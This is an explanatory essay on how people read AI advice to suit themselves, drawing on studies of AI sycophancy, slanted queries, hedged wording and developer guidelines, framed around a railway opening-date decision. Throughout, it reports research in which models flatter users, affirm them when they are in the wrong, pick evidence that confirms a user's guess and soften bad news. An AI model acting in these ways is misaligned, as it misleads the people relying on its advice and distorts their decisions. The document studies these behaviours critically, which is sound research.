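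### What an even tone may hide

An answer's tone is separate from its balance, since an AI can calmly recommend delay or set out both sides in alarming language. A calm answer might keep the director from becoming defensive. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues praised the respectful, neutral tone of the balanced answers more often than that of the models' normal answers. However, the answers also differed in content, and people who like an answer's tone may still ignore its warning.

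A calm tone can also make a serious problem sound minor. Suppose the director thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the signalling fault is dangerous, and asks an engineer who stays calm about 95 per cent of minor faults but only 20 per cent of dangerous ones. If the engineer is calm, the director can lower that estimate to about 8 per cent. If an AI describes every fault calmly, its tone contains no information and the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. A director who interprets the AI's calm as if it were the engineer's will wrongly lower it to about 8 per cent.

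An even tone does not necessarily cause selective reading, since the director and the head of operations could both mistake it for reassurance. It would cause selective reading if the director took it as reassurance while the head of operations attributed it to the way chatbots write. People do sometimes rely on tone over content, as some relatives did in Zier and colleagues' study of medical prognoses.

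In experiments, the way an AI communicates has had mixed effects on decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked them again. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality did not reliably change the rankings, but fitting its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values did change them, and raised the share of people who reconsidered from 35 to 59 per cent. The paper also describes an experiment by Ruijten in which a system with a dominant style was more persuasive but less liked, so a more forceful manner may sometimes make a warning more persuasive.

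Neither experiment tested selective reading or varied how serious or urgent a warning sounded. Wu and colleagues compared confident and hedged answers, but an AI's apparent certainty is separate from the seriousness of its warning, since an engineer can be completely certain about a trivial fault. To test whether calm wording encourages selective reading, a researcher could give people who favour March and people who oppose it the same warning in calm or urgent language, then ask how dangerous the AI considers the fault. If calm wording lowered both groups' answers equally, it would be making the danger less clear to everyone, whereas a drop mainly among those who favour March would show that they were using the tone to support the reading they preferred.

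## Does the AI fit its advice to the user's view before the user reads it?

So far, the director and the head of operations have read the same answer. In practice, each would probably ask the AI separately, and they might get different answers. If the director's answer favours March and the head of operations' favours delay, both can read their answers accurately and still bring the board opposite advice.

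The AI's advice can fit the user's view because of how the user words the question, or because the AI is sycophantic. The director might ask "What are the advantages of opening in March?" while the head of operations asks "What could go wrong if we open in March?", and the AI answers the question each of them asked. A sycophantic AI might give them different answers even if they asked the same question, because it picks up which answer each would prefer and favours it.

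Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Financial Advice* that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, recommended that men and women put different shares of their savings into equities. Two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the other third arose from gender labels on otherwise identical prompts. The proportions may be different for users who differ in their views, but the result shows that two people can get different advice mainly because of how they ask.

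### Asking a slanted question

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms were one-sided, such as a search for caffeine's risks but not its benefits. The terms tended to match people's beliefs, but only weakly (correlations between 0.13 and 0.24).

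The correlation was 0.34 when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of them said they had written the search term to confirm what they believed. Leaving out that 8 per cent hardly changed the result, so people can evidently slant a question without meaning to.

To measure the slant's effect, the researchers assigned search terms at random. People who searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" ended up with more favourable views than people who searched for "nuclear energy is bad", and the same pattern appeared on five other topics. The search results caused the difference, because beliefs did not differ in another group that saw identical results under different terms.

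ChatGPT's answers had a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to a slanted query such as "gas prices will go up" or "gas prices will go down". On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, people who read answers to opposite queries ended up with views about half a standard deviation apart. The answers had this effect even though they acknowledged the other side. An answer about the benefits of caffeine, for example, also mentioned insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

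The ChatGPT study does not cleanly separate the two routes. A user who enters "Nuclear energy is good" is requesting a particular kind of material but also suggesting what they think, and the model could have responded to either.

Slanted questions also explain only a small part of why people keep their beliefs. In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine, searched Google and rated their beliefs again. Among those who used their own search terms, each extra point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 extra points of final belief. Among those who had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", the figure was 0.55. The difference was statistically significant, but beliefs mostly persisted in both groups.

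### Giving a broader answer

Users don't easily correct the slant themselves. In a study of 130 people, making a second search did not weaken the link between initial and final beliefs. Asking people before the search how their beliefs might differ if they had used the opposite term helped more. It roughly halved the gap between people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned to search for its risks.

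Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed the results instead. In their chatbot version, 793 people wrote a question about how age affects mental abilities, and ChatGPT answered in about 250 words at most. The researchers told it to make some answers as relevant and accurate as possible, and to cover pros, cons and several perspectives in others. People who read the broader answers viewed ageing more positively afterwards, with an average rating of 3.98 compared with 3.40, and found the answers just as useful and relevant.

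The broader answers clearly changed people's beliefs, but the comparison was between two groups' average beliefs, so it doesn't show that opposite sides moved closer together. The caffeine study with 751 people is a better test because it tracked each person's starting belief, and its effect was modest. A broad answer is also much like a balanced one, and readers of balanced material tend to find their own side's case stronger. Leung and Urminsky found that broad results could still change minds on topics such as caffeine, but they expect less change on politically polarised topics.

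Some products already broaden questions before answering. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But Bing did not do this consistently, and slanted searches about caffeine still led people to different beliefs.

### When the model takes the user's side

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they describe a situation. A model could do one of these without the others.

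Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user but still tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

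Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The clearest comparison uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

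These percentages leave out answers that took no clear position:

endorsement rate = answers that affirm the action / (answers that affirm it + answers that explicitly do not)

The typical model explicitly affirmed or disagreed with the user in only about 885 of its answers to the 3,027 general requests for advice, so more than two-thirds of its answers did neither. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that a seemingly neutral answer can still affirm the user. If someone writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the model offers suggestions without questioning X, the user may conclude that X is fine. The results held up when the researchers also counted implicit affirmation, but the researchers did not ask users how they would read such answers.

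Three experiments with 2,405 people tested what sycophancy does to users. In the first two, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts, and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

In all three, people who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the discussions of real conflicts, the differences were about 1 point and half a point, respectively, on seven-point scales. People also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its answers higher. Their judgements did not differ significantly between warm and mechanical replies, or between replies the researchers said came from an AI and those they said came from a person.

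Part of the effect may come from what the sycophantic model left out. Cheng and colleagues report in the 2025 version that the model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their perspective. Even a user who read its advice correctly would then have had less reason to apologise.

These experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that did not. No participants judged the conflict without AI advice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the sycophantic model making people more self-righteous and how much from the other model making them less so.

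Slanted content may affect users' attitudes more than a sycophantic tone does. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting that varied the two separately. Information slanted for or against the policy strongly affected attitudes, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either.

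### Choosing evidence that fits the user's guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses a simple model to show that an AI can mislead people without saying anything false or flattering. In the model, a user tells the AI their hypothesis, and the AI gives an example that fits it. The user assumes that the example is a fair sample of the world, applies Bayes' rule, and becomes more confident, even though the AI chose the example because of the hypothesis.

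Suppose 100 users are trying to work out a rule for number sequences. They think "up by two" and "even numbers" are equally likely, so 50 propose each rule to the AI. Every example that fits the first rule goes up by two, but only one in ten examples that fit the second rule does. The 50 users who proposed "up by two" see a sequence such as 8, 10, 12, and so do 5 of the others. After updating by Bayes' rule, these 55 users are about 91 per cent sure of "up by two". The remaining 45 see some other even sequence and become certain of "even numbers".

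Average confidence in "up by two" is still 50 per cent. Every user has become much surer of one rule or the other, but the group is no closer to the truth, because the true rule did not affect which examples the AI chose. The users' only mistake is to think that the examples are independent of what they told the AI; none of them has a confirmation bias.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a version of Wason's number task. Everyone first saw the sequence 2, 4, 6. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants proposed a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for each group.

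| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No instruction on choosing, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% | not given |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect on people as the one instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. They also became far less confident, which was reasonable because most first guesses were wrong.

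Batista and Griffiths suggest that the unprompted chatbot may have taken a user's stated guess as a request for examples to check it against. If so, it was more like an AI answering a slanted question than one detecting what the user wants and trying to please them. Some comparisons are also uncertain. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance, and 16 per cent of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

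### A slanted AI that brought people closer together

In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that an AI which favours users' leanings brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although results like those above suggest it would push them further apart.

Each participant faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, or how much tax someone owed. They first stated which way they leaned, for example towards sending "little or nothing". They then decided either without a chat or after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary AI or a more sycophantic one. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o. The more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

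The researchers measured choices in standard deviations and compared people who leaned towards a higher choice with people who leaned towards a lower one:

change in the gap = effect of the chat on people leaning high − effect on people leaning low

A positive result means that the chat drove the two groups apart, and a negative one means that it brought them together.

| | Ordinary AI | More sycophantic AI |
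|---|---|---|
| How much likelier the AI was to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of the AI's arguments that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on people leaning high | −0.11 | −0.01* |
| Effect on people leaning low | +0.10 | +0.02* |
| Change in the gap | −0.22 | −0.03* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The ordinary AI was clearly slanted, yet both groups moved against their own leaning after talking to it. Without a chat, the gap between the groups was 1.03 standard deviations, and the conversations closed about a fifth of it. The estimates suggested convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, on how much people would pay for coffee, showed even weak evidence of divergence. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

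The more sycophantic AI removed nearly all of the convergence, but it did not leave people further apart than they would have been with no chat.

Few researchers expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, what would happen if the AI was sycophantic, and 82.3 per cent predicted divergence. The survey mentioned sycophancy first, which may have encouraged the experts to expect harm.

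The size of the effect depends partly on how the researchers treat three tasks that each had only two options. Someone who has chosen one of two options can only move towards the other, so even random changes of mind after a chat would narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices for these tasks, the gap narrowed by 0.13, compared with about 0.21 in the equivalent analysis using choices. Random changes of mind do not explain the whole result, since the ordinary AI also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

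All 102 other models that the researchers tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less slanted than the ordinary AI in the experiment, and there was no clear trend in slant after 2024.

The three groups of researchers used different comparisons, which may explain much of the apparent conflict. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot taught people less than a random sample of evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that an AI taking the user's side had worse effects than one that did not. Conlon and Schwardmann compared talking to an ordinary AI with having no conversation. An AI can be worse than an impartial advisor and still better than no advisor, particularly if more than a third of its arguments go against the user.

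Users may like some agreement from an AI without wanting as much as possible. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments liked the sycophantic model more than one that disagreed with them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version of the AI slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already agreed with them fairly often.

The subject of the advice could also matter. Most people have no long-held opinion about how to split a research bonus, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves someone's identity.

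### Do users allow for the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an AI to favor their views, correct for this, and still learn from what it tells them. This resembles Bayesian discounting of sources, except that users correct for a known slant instead of doubting the AI in general.

The opening date illustrates their model. Suppose the director expects the line to be ready in week 10 of the year and the head of operations expects week 22. The AI's own estimate is week 16, but it shifts its answer three weeks towards each user's view, telling the director week 13 and the head of operations week 19. If both know about the shift, they reverse it and recover week 16. If each then moves their original estimate halfway towards week 16, they end at weeks 13 and 19, and the gap between them falls from 12 weeks to 6.

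The general formula is:

change in the gap = weight on the AI × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

The table uses a weight of one half.

| Actual slant | Slant users expect | The AI's answers | Final views | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 13 and 19 | 13 and 19 | 6 weeks |
| 3 weeks | none | 13 and 19 | 11.5 and 20.5 | 9 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 and 22 | 11.5 and 20.5 | 9 weeks |
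| 9 weeks | none | 7 and 25 | 8.5 and 23.5 | 15 weeks |

The second row is a problem for the explanation because these users take the AI's answers at face value and still come closer together. They do so because a three-week slant is small compared with their initial disagreement. In this model, users move apart only if the slant they fail to expect is more than half the initial gap. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that people allow for slant. Neither does the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic AI, since a larger slant would also weaken convergence among users who don't allow for it.

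One piece of more direct evidence from Conlon and Schwardmann is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. The model predicts this if experience teaches people to expect sycophancy. But the frequent users also found the conversations considerably more useful, so they may have given the AI's advice more weight. That would increase convergence even if they did not know the advice was slanted.

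There is better evidence that people learned from the content. They became more accurate, and they converged more when the AI gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. The researchers found no sign that extra time to think caused the convergence, or that supportive comments made criticism easier to accept. These are correlations within the conversations, so they are only suggestive.

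*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. The AI therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to be true. Users who underestimate this tilt mistake the AI's attempts to please them for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs and they can become more polarised.

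Sophisticated users anticipate the tilt and remove the predictable part, but they can still learn less than they would from an impartial AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the AI shifts every answer by an amount that does not depend on the facts, so a user who knows the amount can subtract it and lose nothing. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. For example, an AI that tries to please the director might write "possible, though there are real concerns" about both a moderate risk and a serious one. A director who knows that the AI softens bad news may still be unable to tell which risk it is describing.

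The experiment provides some support for this concern. The more sycophantic AI mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often than the ordinary one. Convergence may have fallen partly because users had less to learn. Even users who allow for flattery can't recover facts that the AI left out.

Egorov and Sonin also predict that the political distortion is worst when people's preferences conflict with their prior beliefs. The director, who wants a March opening and thinks it feasible, would be at less risk than the engineer, who wants March but expects the signals to fail. A pleasing answer could lead the engineer to dismiss a justified worry. This is a theoretical result about political advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment cannot test it because it recorded a single leaning for each decision, without separating what people wanted from what they believed.

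### Reading a slanted answer

On average, people moved against their leanings after talking to the ordinary AI, even though most of its arguments supported those leanings. If people reliably took in only the arguments for their own side, their leanings should have strengthened, so many of them must have taken in the opposing arguments or facts. This is good evidence against a strong and universal form of selective reading, at least in short conversations about unfamiliar decisions.

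The average result does not rule out selective reading by some users or of some answers. Conlon and Schwardmann did not vary how ambiguous the advice was or ask participants what they thought it recommended. Their participants could also ask the AI what it meant, unlike a board member who sees only the director's summary.

Ambiguity would also make it harder to correct for slant. A director who suspects that the AI has moved its estimate three weeks towards March can add three weeks back. If the AI calls March "possible", the director can't make a similar correction without knowing whether it would have written "unlikely" to someone who had not mentioned hoping for March.

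## What makes AI advice harder to read to suit oneself?

The director and the head of operations could both quote the March answer because it left so much open. An AI with the same information could have written this instead:

> I recommend announcing June rather than March. I put the chance that signal testing finishes by 1 March at about 35 per cent. The main remaining test covers the equipment that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track, so the line cannot open without that test. If the equipment passes its first full test by 15 January, March becomes likely enough to announce. Nothing here supports announcing March now, even provisionally.

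The new answer makes the AI's view clear, even though the AI still doesn't know whether the railway's tests will finish in time. It should state that uncertainty because the decision depends on it. An advisor can always be clear about its own view, and if it doesn't have one, it can write "I can't recommend a date until I know how the tests are going".

### Rewriting the March answer

| Change to the answer | Ambiguity it removes | Evidence |
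|---|---|---|
| State the recommendation first | Whether "may be prudent" recommends delay or only mentions it | Experiments on direct answers, but not on their position |
| Give a number | How likely "possible" is | Strong for neutral readers, weaker for hopeful ones |
| Name the fact that would change the recommendation | What March depends on, and how serious the "real concerns" are | Reasoning alone |
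| Name the decision that the advice does not support | Whether anyone can cite the answer in favour of March | Reasoning alone, with some indirect support |

Readers often supply a recommendation when they don't find one. Collins and Mandel's participants took "unlikely" as advice not to buy shares, although the advisor had recommended nothing. In the trial with relatives of people with lung disease, participants thought the doctor was more optimistic when the answers were indirect. Coppock's experiments suggest that when a text clearly takes a side, readers with opposing views usually shift them in the same direction. None of these studies tested whether the recommendation should come first. The argument for putting it first is that people who stop reading early, or quote only one line to a board, will still have the main point.

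Readers agree much more on what numbers mean than on what words such as "possible" mean, but the event a number refers to must also be clearly defined. "A 35 per cent chance of March" could refer to the tests finishing, the line opening, or the line opening without trouble.

A number also doesn't choose a date by itself. Suppose that announcing March and missing it would cost the railway *C*, while waiting until June when March would have worked would cost *D*. Announcing March is the better choice only if:

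chance that March works > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If a missed date costs £3 million and a needless delay costs £1 million, choosing March makes sense only if the chance of meeting that date is above 75 per cent, so a forecast of 35 per cent is far too low. If a missed date costs only £400,000, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent and the same forecast favours March. Two people can therefore read the forecast correctly and still choose different dates, so the AI should give its recommendation as well.

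The threshold also shows what evidence should change the recommendation. By Bayes' rule, raising the chance from 35 to 75 per cent takes evidence about 5.6 times as likely if the tests will finish on time as if they won't. An optimistic email from the contractor is not enough, because contractors send those in either case. Suppose 80 per cent of projects that finish on time pass the first full test by 15 January, compared with 10 per cent of those that finish late. A pass by that date would then raise the chance to 81 per cent. If the advice names this test, a hopeful director can check the result instead of arguing about the AI's tone.

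The last sentence of the new answer makes it harder to misquote. Most of the senders in Thaler, Toma and Wang's experiments seemed to dislike lying. A director who shares that dislike could still repeat the word "possible" to the board, but would find it harder to cite an answer that explicitly rejects a March announcement. Too many such warnings would make answers tedious, so the AI should save them for the decision the user is most likely to get wrong.

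### Judging before reading

Clear wording can prevent people from misunderstanding advice, but they may still not follow it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets of people's yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's judgement, the person adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time.

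One precaution is to write down a judgement before asking the AI. In Green and Chen's larger experiment, people who did this showed much less racial difference in how they used a risk score. The director could also record the deciding criteria, for example "announce March only if the chance of finishing the tests is at least 75 per cent". Otherwise the director could see the AI's 35 per cent and decide that 30 would have been enough. This second suggestion rests on reasoning alone. People may also feel they have to defend a judgement they have written down.

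Berger and colleagues propose that the person who made the first judgement should not also decide whether the AI is right. In their procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer is accepted. If they disagree, a second person, who has also judged the case without the AI's help, breaks the tie.

If each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then:

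accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, the procedure is right 82.6 per cent of the time. Someone who receives the AI's advice and responds as people typically did in the data would be right only 75.4 per cent of the time, less often than the AI alone.

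The real gains were smaller, partly because people and AIs tend to get the same cases wrong. Berger and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from more than 41,000 existing judgements by 1,229 people rather than running it live. In all ten data sets, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

| When the person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Final answer right, with AI advice | Final answer right, with a tie-breaker |
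|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

The tie-breaker accepts far more of the AI's correct answers, but also more of its errors. On these figures, the procedure is worthwhile only if the AI is right in at least 47 per cent of disagreements. It also needs a competent second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. When the AI explained its advice, the procedure did worse in 3 of 16 comparisons, all of them about spotting fake hotel reviews, which people on their own judged correctly only 51 per cent of the time.

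The railway could use this procedure to answer "Will signal testing finish by 1 March?", but it is less suited to "When should we open?", which also depends on what a delay would cost. A signalling engineer from another line would make a better tie-breaker than the head of operations, who already opposes opening in March. Nobody could read the AI's prose selectively, because nobody would have to interpret it, but the director would also miss the AI's reasons, including the test result that could make March realistic.

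### Keeping hopes out of the question

Models tend to argue for the user's leaning, so the director should leave out "we're hoping to open in March" but still supply the facts, such as the test schedule and the cost of a delay. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test whether people who hide their leaning make better decisions, so this advice is an inference from how models respond. A director who has already mentioned the hope can start several new conversations, saying in some that they hope to open in March and in others June, and see what consistently changes in the advice.

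Decision makers find it harder to hide a leaning when the AI asks questions before answering. Their replies can supply missing conditions and make the advice less ambiguous, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions can also make people less careful. In their experiment, 180 people worked through everyday decisions, each with three fixed requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a door lock that someone had to install within one week.

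| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions made people more willing to accept any answer, but hardly changed how well they told good answers from bad ones. The gap in acceptance between good and bad answers was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers now fitted people's preferences. But of the people the assistant questioned, 60 per cent accepted an answer if its flaw concerned something it had asked about, and 43 per cent did if the flaw concerned something else. People who were questioned also felt that the assistant understood them better, but did not trust it more in general.

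The experiment did not measure people's initial leanings, so it is evidence about overreliance, not selective reading, but it still suggests a risk for the director. If an AI has asked about the mayor's expectations, it may seem to have taken everything into account, but the director has also told it which answer would please. Having the criteria to hand may not help much, because participants could see the requirements beside the chat and still accepted many flawed answers. The director should check the advice against each criterion in turn.

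### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be objective seems to do little to reduce their bias. In a new version of the death penalty experiment in 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The instruction to be objective had little effect, but the question greatly reduced the students' bias. This fits Kunda's point that people who reason selectively usually believe they are already being objective.

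The director could apply the same test to the original March answer by asking, "If the AI had written these words about a plan I opposed, would I say it had approved the plan?" The 1984 experiment did not involve AI advice, but a similar question about the opposite search term helped Leung and Urminsky's participants. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which questions that made users reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

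Users can ask the AI for the case against their plan, but an AI can produce objections to a sound plan as well as an unsound one. Objections alone are therefore almost no evidence of whether the March plan is sound. The director needs to look for one that can be checked, such as a test that the schedule omits. An opposing case also isn't a fair sample of the evidence. In Batista and Griffiths' number task, random examples helped people more than examples chosen to contradict their guesses. Asking the AI for all the major evidence about the signals, without naming a preferred date, may be better.

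### Restating the advice and showing it to someone else

Doctors sometimes ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, a technique called teach-back. The director could similarly summarize the AI's recommendation in one sentence and ask the AI whether the summary is accurate. Catching a misreading this way could change decisions, since some of Wu and colleagues' participants moved against the AI's advice while thinking they were following it.

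But a sycophantic AI might approve a flattering summary. The director could instead start a new conversation, paste in the original answer and both colleagues' summaries without saying who wrote which, and ask what each summary leaves out. For the March answer, an accurate check would find that both summaries omit something important. The case for this procedure is based only on reasoning.

A colleague should also read the original exchange, including the question. The board heard opposite recommendations partly because it saw only summaries. Knowing that someone else will read the exchange may make the director more careful, but this seems to depend on who the reader is and when the director finds out. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they will have to explain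 their judgement to someone whose opinion they do not know. It also helps if that person cares about accuracy and how the judgement was reached. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons they were right.

A director who shows the board the AI's answer after announcing March will therefore probably defend the announcement. The director would do better to arrange beforehand for a colleague with no known view to read the director's criteria, the question and the answer.

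Accountability can reduce excessive trust in machines too. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students using an imperfect automated aid in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But people who expect blame for a bad result may also use the AI's advice to deflect it, as Albright suggests Kentucky's judges did with bail recommendations.

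### What developers ask of their models

Users would need fewer precautions if models gave clearer advice. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith that describes how the company wants the models to behave. It defines "epistemic cowardice" as "giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people" and counts it as a breach of honesty, along with misleading people through selective emphasis. It also says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

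Under these rules, Claude could write "a later date may be prudent" if it were undecided, but not to spare the director's feelings. The director cannot tell from the wording which reason Claude had. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views. They worry that a model that talks to so many people could make their opinions more alike.

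The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more detailed instructions (OpenAI, 2025). It ranks outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. This gives a model reason to drop needless hedges and keep justified ones. But OpenAI does not say how much worse each outcome is than the last, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it stops hedging.

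Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should by default express doubt in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and "avoid quantifying" it unless the user or developer asks. A director who wants "35 per cent" instead of "possible" may therefore have to ask for it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule in the Spec's December 2025 and August 2026 updates, although both updates included minor edits that the notes do not describe.

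The Spec also encourages balanced answers on some subjects. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants the model to give relevant context without taking a stance. On legal, medical and financial matters, it wants the model to give information "without providing definitive advice". In one sample exchange, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. The model says it can't give direct financial advice, mentions that index funds suit most people better, and offers to set out the case for and against buying. A user who already wants to buy could easily find support in the case for buying.

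Other parts of the Spec would make answers harder to read selectively. Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, models should answer "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". On disputed topics, they should give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. If nine out of ten engineers thought March was impossible, the answer would not give the tenth engineer's view equal space.

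OpenAI also says that a model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only explicit instructions should override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, whereas models can adapt their style to less direct cues. The rule about expressing uncertainty is among those that can adapt to such cues. A model might therefore keep the same assessment of March but phrase its doubts more gently for a hopeful director, who would see only the phrasing if the answer contained no number. OpenAI adds that the Spec is a target that its models do not yet follow perfectly.

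The research organisation Forethought has drafted guidance closer to the rewritten March answer. Its *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes that models ask clarifying questions where necessary, but "if they're asking for a recommendation and you have enough context, give it". When a model disagrees with the user, the guidance is to "State your view, give your reason, and move on." It also proposes that models gently mention biases that anyone in the user's position might have, and question whether an important decision is being rushed.

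The author spent a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions very tentative. The draft compares imagined ideal answers with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in four scenarios, but does not test how users would respond. One of the ideal answers is easy to read selectively. The head of an AI company asks for help deciding whether to pause development after safety warnings. The model says that it can't tell them what is right and that both sides have serious arguments, but it also asks under what conditions they would pause, which encourages them to set a criterion. In another scenario, the model recommends giving more computing power to a safety team and admits that this partly reflects its view of what would benefit society. The user can reject that view and still know what the model recommends.

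### The risks of clearer advice

Clearer advice may make people follow an AI when it is wrong. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, people resisted wrong advice much less often when it was direct than when it was implied, and followed correct advice only slightly more often. If the study's figures are accurate, direct advice produces better responses only when the AI is right in more than about 70 per cent of disagreements. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in about 62 per cent of disagreements, so implied advice would produce slightly better responses.

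This comparison is rough, because it combines different tasks and the slight gain from direct advice could be due to chance. Still, the figures show that clearer advice can have a drawback. The effect also depends on the reader, since a firm recommendation may help a director who tends to dismiss unwelcome warnings, but a weaker one may be safer for a director who trusts the AI too much.

Making advice obscure is a poor way to prevent overreliance, because it also leads people to ignore good advice. Having people record their own judgement before reading the AI's answer, or ask a second person to read it, can slow them down without hiding the AI's recommendation. Zheng and colleagues cite studies in which making people deliberate reduced overreliance, although people liked it less. An AI can also recommend June clearly while stating that the recommendation may be wrong.

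A falsely precise number could do more harm than an honest hedge. Models often express more or less confidence than their accuracy justifies, and asking for a percentage does not guarantee a better estimate. "35 per cent" may also sound calculated when it is only a guess. OpenAI warns against false precision with the example of a model claiming that exactly 127 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, when the evidence supports only "over 100".

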